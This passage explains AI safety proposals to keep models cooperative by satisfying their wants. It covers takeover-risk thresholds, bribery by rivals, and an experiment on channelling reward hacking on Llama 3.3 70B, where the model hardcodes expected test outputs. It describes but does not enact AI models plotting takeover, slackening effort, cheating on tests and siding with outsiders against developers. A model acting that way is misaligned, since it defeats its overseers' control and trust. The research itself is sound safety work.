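Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable AI would ever be content. In another supplement to their book, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that a set of wants is insatiable if any one of them is. People, for example, want only so much oxygen but keep wanting to improve the world. A goal that the AI can never be certain it has achieved, such as Bostrom's example of making ten paperclips, has the same effect. They add that even an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems might ruin the Earth while acquiring them, much as people destroy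 chimpanzees' forests for land and wood without malice toward the chimpanzees.

This objection is strongest for an AI that can take what it wants at little risk. A weaker model with an insatiable want also has to consider what it would lose by failing, and the payment increases that loss. Mallen agrees that satiation would not restrain a vastly superhuman AI. By the condition above, no payment below 1 deters a model that is certain of winning. Mallen hopes the payments would keep less capable models cooperative long enough to help people prepare for stronger ones.

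### Contentment and effort

Mallen's early readers disagreed most about whether a satisfied model would still work hard. Some saw no reason it wouldn't, while others thought a lack of effort would almost certainly make the plan fail.

In theory, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to keep a model working when the other 0.99 of its reward is guaranteed. A model that wants only reward, and doesn't dislike effort, will work as hard for the last 0.01 as for the whole amount. A model with any other preference may not. Suppose another hour of checking its code would raise a model's chance of earning the bonus by 30 percentage points. That hour is worth 0.003 in expected reward, so a model that values finishing an hour earlier at 0.005 will stop. Without the guaranteed payment, the full reward of 1 would depend on the result, the hour would be worth 0.3, and the model would carry on.

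Training may also have balanced several drives against one another, so that satisfying one disrupts the rest. Mallen replies that developers can measure any loss of usefulness before they adopt the plan, and that a large loss would be somewhat reassuring. A model that pursued reward strategically would still work for the bonus, so one that slackens is probably not pursuing reward single-mindedly enough to plan a takeover for it. That may be true, but the developers would still have a less useful model and a commercial reason to stop satisfying its wants.

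Satiation might improve results on work that people can't check. If a model cuts corners because it wants a high score, guaranteeing the score removes that reason. Developers could then drop the bonus too, so that the model no longer has to guess what a grader will like. The model would then have no selfish reason to do the work, so it would have to care about helping.

If a satisfied model does put in less effort, developers could train it to work as hard as before. Mallen expects that a little training might be enough, because the model already has the skills. But training a model to care about a small bonus could make it less content with what it already receives. He calls this hedonic adaptation, the habituation to good fortune that Dubey and colleagues modelled.

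Suppose a model is certain to be rewarded if it cooperates, and losing that reward would be 50 times as bad for it as gaining control would be good. It would need a 98% chance of success before trying to take control. If training reduced that ratio to 2, it would need only a 67% chance.

Developers could repeat the lotteries after training and adjust the payment if the model had come to want something different, but this would fail if nothing cheap satisfied it any more. Mallen suspects that the conflict may be fundamental, since success has to matter a great deal to a model that tries very hard. His later Redwood Research survey, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), adds that satiation becomes less effective if developers keep training a model on the work it does in deployment.

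### Trust and rival offers

A model has good reasons to doubt its developers when they promise it something in return for cooperating. They control much of what it believes, and they may have less reason to keep the promise once they no longer need its cooperation. Mallen proposes that developers keep every promise from the start, including those they make during experiments.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a similar bargain but would train the model to treat money and other resources as having diminishing returns. Such a model would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals turned out to be wrong, it should also prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. Forethought suggests that about 10 cents a day might be enough, an amount small enough for developers to promise credibly. The plan depends on the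 trained risk aversion carrying over to new situations, which Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) examine in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

If a model's wants take few resources to satisfy, others can also bribe it with few resources. Redwood Research warns that an outsider, or a copy of the model with ambitions of its own, could promise it rewards for helping against the developers. A model that already gets 0.99 of what it wants has almost nothing to gain from such an offer, provided it expects the developers' rewards to continue. But if it thinks the developers have only a 50% chance of staying in control, their rewards are worth about 0.5 to it, and an outsider whose promise it trusts at 80% can outbid them.

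A model's wants may also change after developers measure them. One copy of the model might pick up a larger goal during a long or impossible task and pass it to other copies through shared memory. The survey recommends more work on satiation, but describes it as "currently quite speculative".

### Training in a want that developers can satisfy

A model that has learned in training to end a program early whenever a test looks hard may do so by reflex, without wanting anything, and a guaranteed score won't stop it. In April 2026 Anders Woodruff and Mallen proposed a remedy in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the model to want only a high score on its current task. This is meant to make any cheating the model learns come from that one want, as a dam's spillway carries off excess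 water. In deployment, developers would satisfy the want by telling the model that it will get full marks whatever it does.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (May 2026) reports a first experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could see all the tests, so it could pass by writing the expected answers directly into its code.

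First the researchers trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a desire for scores that developers can satisfy. Then they showed it 200 examples in which PRISM-4 was unsatisfied and decided to cheat. During reinforcement learning on 93 problems, they told the model in the prompt that it was unsatisfied. Finally, they told it that it was satisfied and tested it on ten new problems.

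They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to cheat during training so that it doesn't learn to cheat without being asked.

| Training method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Documents and examples about PRISM-4 | About 10% |
| Documents about PRISM-4, no examples | About 100% |
| Best general request to cheat | About 50% |
| Request naming the exact way to cheat | About 0% |

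The comparison gives the PRISM-4 method an advantage, because the models that were asked to cheat had no preparatory training. The most effective request also requires developers to know in advance how a model will cheat, and if they know that, they could often penalize the cheating directly. But the PRISM-4 examples relied on the same knowledge, since they showed the kind of cheating that the later training rewarded.

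The low rate of cheating may have little to do with satiation. Commenters pointed out that the model could have learned to cheat only when the prompt contained certain words. They asked for a comparison in which the training and test prompts differ by some unrelated phrase. If cheating dropped just as far, satiation would not be needed to explain the drop. When told that it was unsatisfied, the model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. This gives some support to the commenters' explanation, because wanting a high score would not have given the model a reason to cheat on those problems.

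The experiment also could not show whether a satisfied model works less hard. Every training problem had a faulty test, so the model learned nothing useful that it could later have held back. The researchers leave this question for future work, and ask whether training a satisfied model on easily checked tasks would maintain its effort.
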